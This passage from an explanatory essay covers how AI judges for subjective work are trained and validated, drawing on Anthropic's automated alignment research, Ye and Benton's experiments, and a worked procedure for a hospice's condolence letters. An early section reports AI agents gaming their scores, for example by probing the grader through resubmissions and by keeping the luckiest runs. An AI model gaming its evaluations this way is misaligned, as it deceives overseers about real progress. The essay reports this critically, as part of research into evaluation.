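Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for two of the methods on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the larger model's initial judgements, which were much weaker for code.

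One of the leading methods also produced no clear gain at full scale. It uses signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees to estimate how far to trust each of the teacher's labels. It corrects the labels by combining these estimates with the student's own opinion, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats the process. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with chat preferences, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that their way of asking for those preferences was too simple, because it allowed the model only a one-letter answer with no reasoning.

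The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- In code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which model had probably written them.
- Some trained the same method many times with different random settings and kept the luckiest result.
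- Some changed one prediction, resubmitted the whole set and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose or fell.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work, because with a higher limit the agents rationed their attempts. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Even so, agents that can check their score as often as they like will tend to pick methods that suit that test, so the results on new tasks are better evidence than the 97%.

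The chat result is encouraging for subjective work because Burns and colleagues had got their weakest results on human preferences, though the two studies used different models and data. Anthropic hopes similar methods could eventually train models to judge fuzzier work, such as how well somebody has planned a research project. But the agents made progress because the server held labels that people had already supplied.

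### A few thousand expert gradings

When a model knows nothing about a person's tastes, that person has to provide examples. Ye and Benton's experiments show how many might be needed and how best to use them.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on short suggested topics, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read AI safety research proposals and, for each, planned the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert and graded the plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median researcher in the field and 100 that of a world-class one. Both experts wrote a detailed critique before giving a score out of 100. The judge that scored outputs during training was always built from the same model as the policy.

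To improve that judge without changing its parameters, Ye and Benton stopped and regraded whenever training began to do harm. With the stories, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The policy writes fresh stories, and the expert grades a sample of them.
2. A strong model reads ten stories with both the expert's gradings and the judge's, and writes a rubric to bring the judge closer to the expert.
3. The researchers repeat step 2 to get 20 rubrics, and keep the three that agree best with the expert on 800 other gradings.
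4. The policy trains for 50 steps on the judge's scores, averaged over several readings.
5. The expert grades 100 new stories. Training continues from step 4 unless the expert's scores have clearly fallen, in which case it stops and the procedure restarts from step 1.

The frequent checks were necessary because the researchers found over-optimisation hard to undo. They used most of the expert gradings for these checks and for choosing between rubrics, and very few for writing the rubrics.

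The other approach was fine-tuning, which trains the judge to reproduce the expert's written gradings. Here the researchers collected new gradings at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the scores to fall. The table compares the approaches and shows savings relative to training directly on the expert's grades, which took on the order of 100,000 grades.

| Judge built from the policy's model | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving |
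|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's instructions | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Improved prompts | up to 35% | 50 times fewer gradings | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, fewer gradings | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, most gradings | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

Better prompts helped the small model that wrote stories, but almost all the gain came from the first regrading. The prompts did not help Haiku, which already recovered slightly more when it judged with the expert's own instructions. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may need less guidance on assigning scores. Haiku and its expert also come from the same developer, so they may have shared some preferences from the start.

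Fine-tuning worked better but needed a large first batch of gradings. With too few, the story judge agreed with the expert less than it had before training. The version that needed the fewest gradings started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each later stage. If an editor took ten minutes to grade each story, 5,000 gradings would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, which is feasible for a company but a lot for a hospice.

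The expert's critiques mattered more than the scores. When the judge learned to predict only the scores, using as many gradings as the version with the most gradings, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. But a judge that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that had both. This could make gradings easier to collect, since a bereaved reader may find it simpler to say that a letter sounds like it came from an insurance company than to decide whether it deserves a 62 or a 67.

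Training the judge on fresh outputs also mattered. Ye and Benton restarted the story-writing policy's training with judges from different rounds, all of which agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories. The policy did not recover the whole gap with the judge that had learned only from those stories, but it did with the judges from the next two rounds, which had also learned from stories written during training.

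The researchers tried two ways of choosing which stories the expert should grade. One picked those on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, and the other picked those on which the judge and expert disagreed most. Neither worked better than a random sample, so a developer can choose outputs at random, at least for writing prompts.

### A model in the expert's place

Ye and Benton's expert was a stronger model, so their results show that a small model can learn a consistent standard from an expert that explains it at length, but not that readers share that standard. The story expert's instructions were to dislike clichés, explicit philosophical musing and overwrought writing, and to have no preference between themes. A reader who enjoys philosophical stories might prefer the untrained model's work.

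Human experts would be harder to learn from than Opus 4.1, whose repeated scores for one story typically varied by only 4 or 5 points and which could write thousands of detailed critiques without getting tired. A person might grade more harshly late in the day, or give a reason other than the one that put them off. Two experts may also disagree. But a person's objections may be simpler than a model's and take fewer examples to learn. These experiments don't show which of these effects would matter most.

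The savings might also differ for other tasks. Ye and Benton studied only two, with one or two training runs per method, and runs with identical data could begin to over-optimise at quite different points.

One response to disagreement is to fit a separate judge to each person. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) does this for stories, training a judge on a small number of one expert's labelled examples and measuring how well it predicts that expert's judgements rather than the group's average. A hospice could do something similar for groups of families, but a newly bereaved family cannot grade dozens of letters before receiving one. It would be kinder to ask them two or three questions about what they would like.

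### Validating a judge of condolence letters

Whichever standard a developer uses, only the people served can show whether the judge has learned it. For the hospice, that means comparing the judge with bereaved readers on letters by the model it is currently training. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Recruit people who have been bereaved, including some who are religious and some who are not.
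2. Have the current policy write two letters for each of 400 requests.
3. Show each pair to three people, in random order, without telling them what the judge chose or which version of the model wrote the letters.
4. Have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order.
5. Compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.
6. Have people compare new letters with letters from before training, again without knowing which are which.
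7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 during training, with new letters each time.

The judge should answer the question the hospice cares about, and the exact wording of that question can matter. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested small trained judges on stories paired with scrambled copies. Some judges failed when asked which story was "more creative", and one seemed to treat "creative" as "unusual", which would favour the scrambled text. Asking which was "better" avoided that problem, but the judges still often failed to detect when a story answered a different prompt. The hospice could add a few pairs in which one letter has its sentences shuffled or was clearly written for another family, since a judge that misses these is not ready for harder comparisons.

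*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares pairs of websites, averages a judge's agreement with people over both orders of each pair, because a judge may favour one position. The hospice should also count how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped, since an average can hide a judge that is often guessing.

Agreement between people sets the human ceiling. Because random guessing would already agree half the time, a useful measure is

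share of the ceiling = (judge's agreement with people − 50%) ÷ (people's agreement with each other − 50%)

If two people agree on 70% of pairs, the ceiling is 20 points above the 50% expected by chance. A judge that agrees with one person on 64% of pairs is 14 points above chance, which is 70% of the ceiling's margin. If people agreed on only 54% of pairs, the ceiling would be too close to chance for the measure to mean much.

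The hospice should keep the pairs on which people disagree. *Beyond Correctness* discarded pairs without a majority for one text, which made the test cleaner but left out the cases where taste matters most. The hospice should also calculate agreement separately for religious and secular readers. If people agree much more within these groups than between them, one judge cannot serve both groups without knowing who will receive the letter.

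With 400 pairs and one person's verdict on each, an agreement rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, compared with about 9 points for 100 pairs. Detecting a change takes more data. A fall from 64% to 58% between two checks could easily be chance with 400 pairs at each check, but probably not with 1,000. Ye and Benton likewise needed about 1,000 gradings to measure clearly how well their judge agreed with the expert. Asking three people about each pair helps, but three opinions on one pair provide less information than one opinion on each of three pairs.

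Agreement between the judge and the expert measured before training soon goes out of date. Ye and Benton found that it fell as the policy trained, and fell faster when the judge was easy to exploit. Sometimes the expert's scores fell even though the two still tended to agree. In step 6, people therefore judge directly whether the letters have improved. If readers prefer the new letters in 125 of 200 comparisons, the improvement is almost certainly real, while 110 of 200 could be luck. If they start to prefer the older letters, the hospice should go back to the earlier model, however much the judge's scores have risen.

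At five minutes a comparison, one round of 400 pairs with three readers each would take about 100 hours, and the 200 comparisons with older letters would take about 17 more. The hospice could use the readers' comments to improve the judge, but it would then need new pairs for the next check, because the judge might score well on the old ones only because it had already seen the answers.
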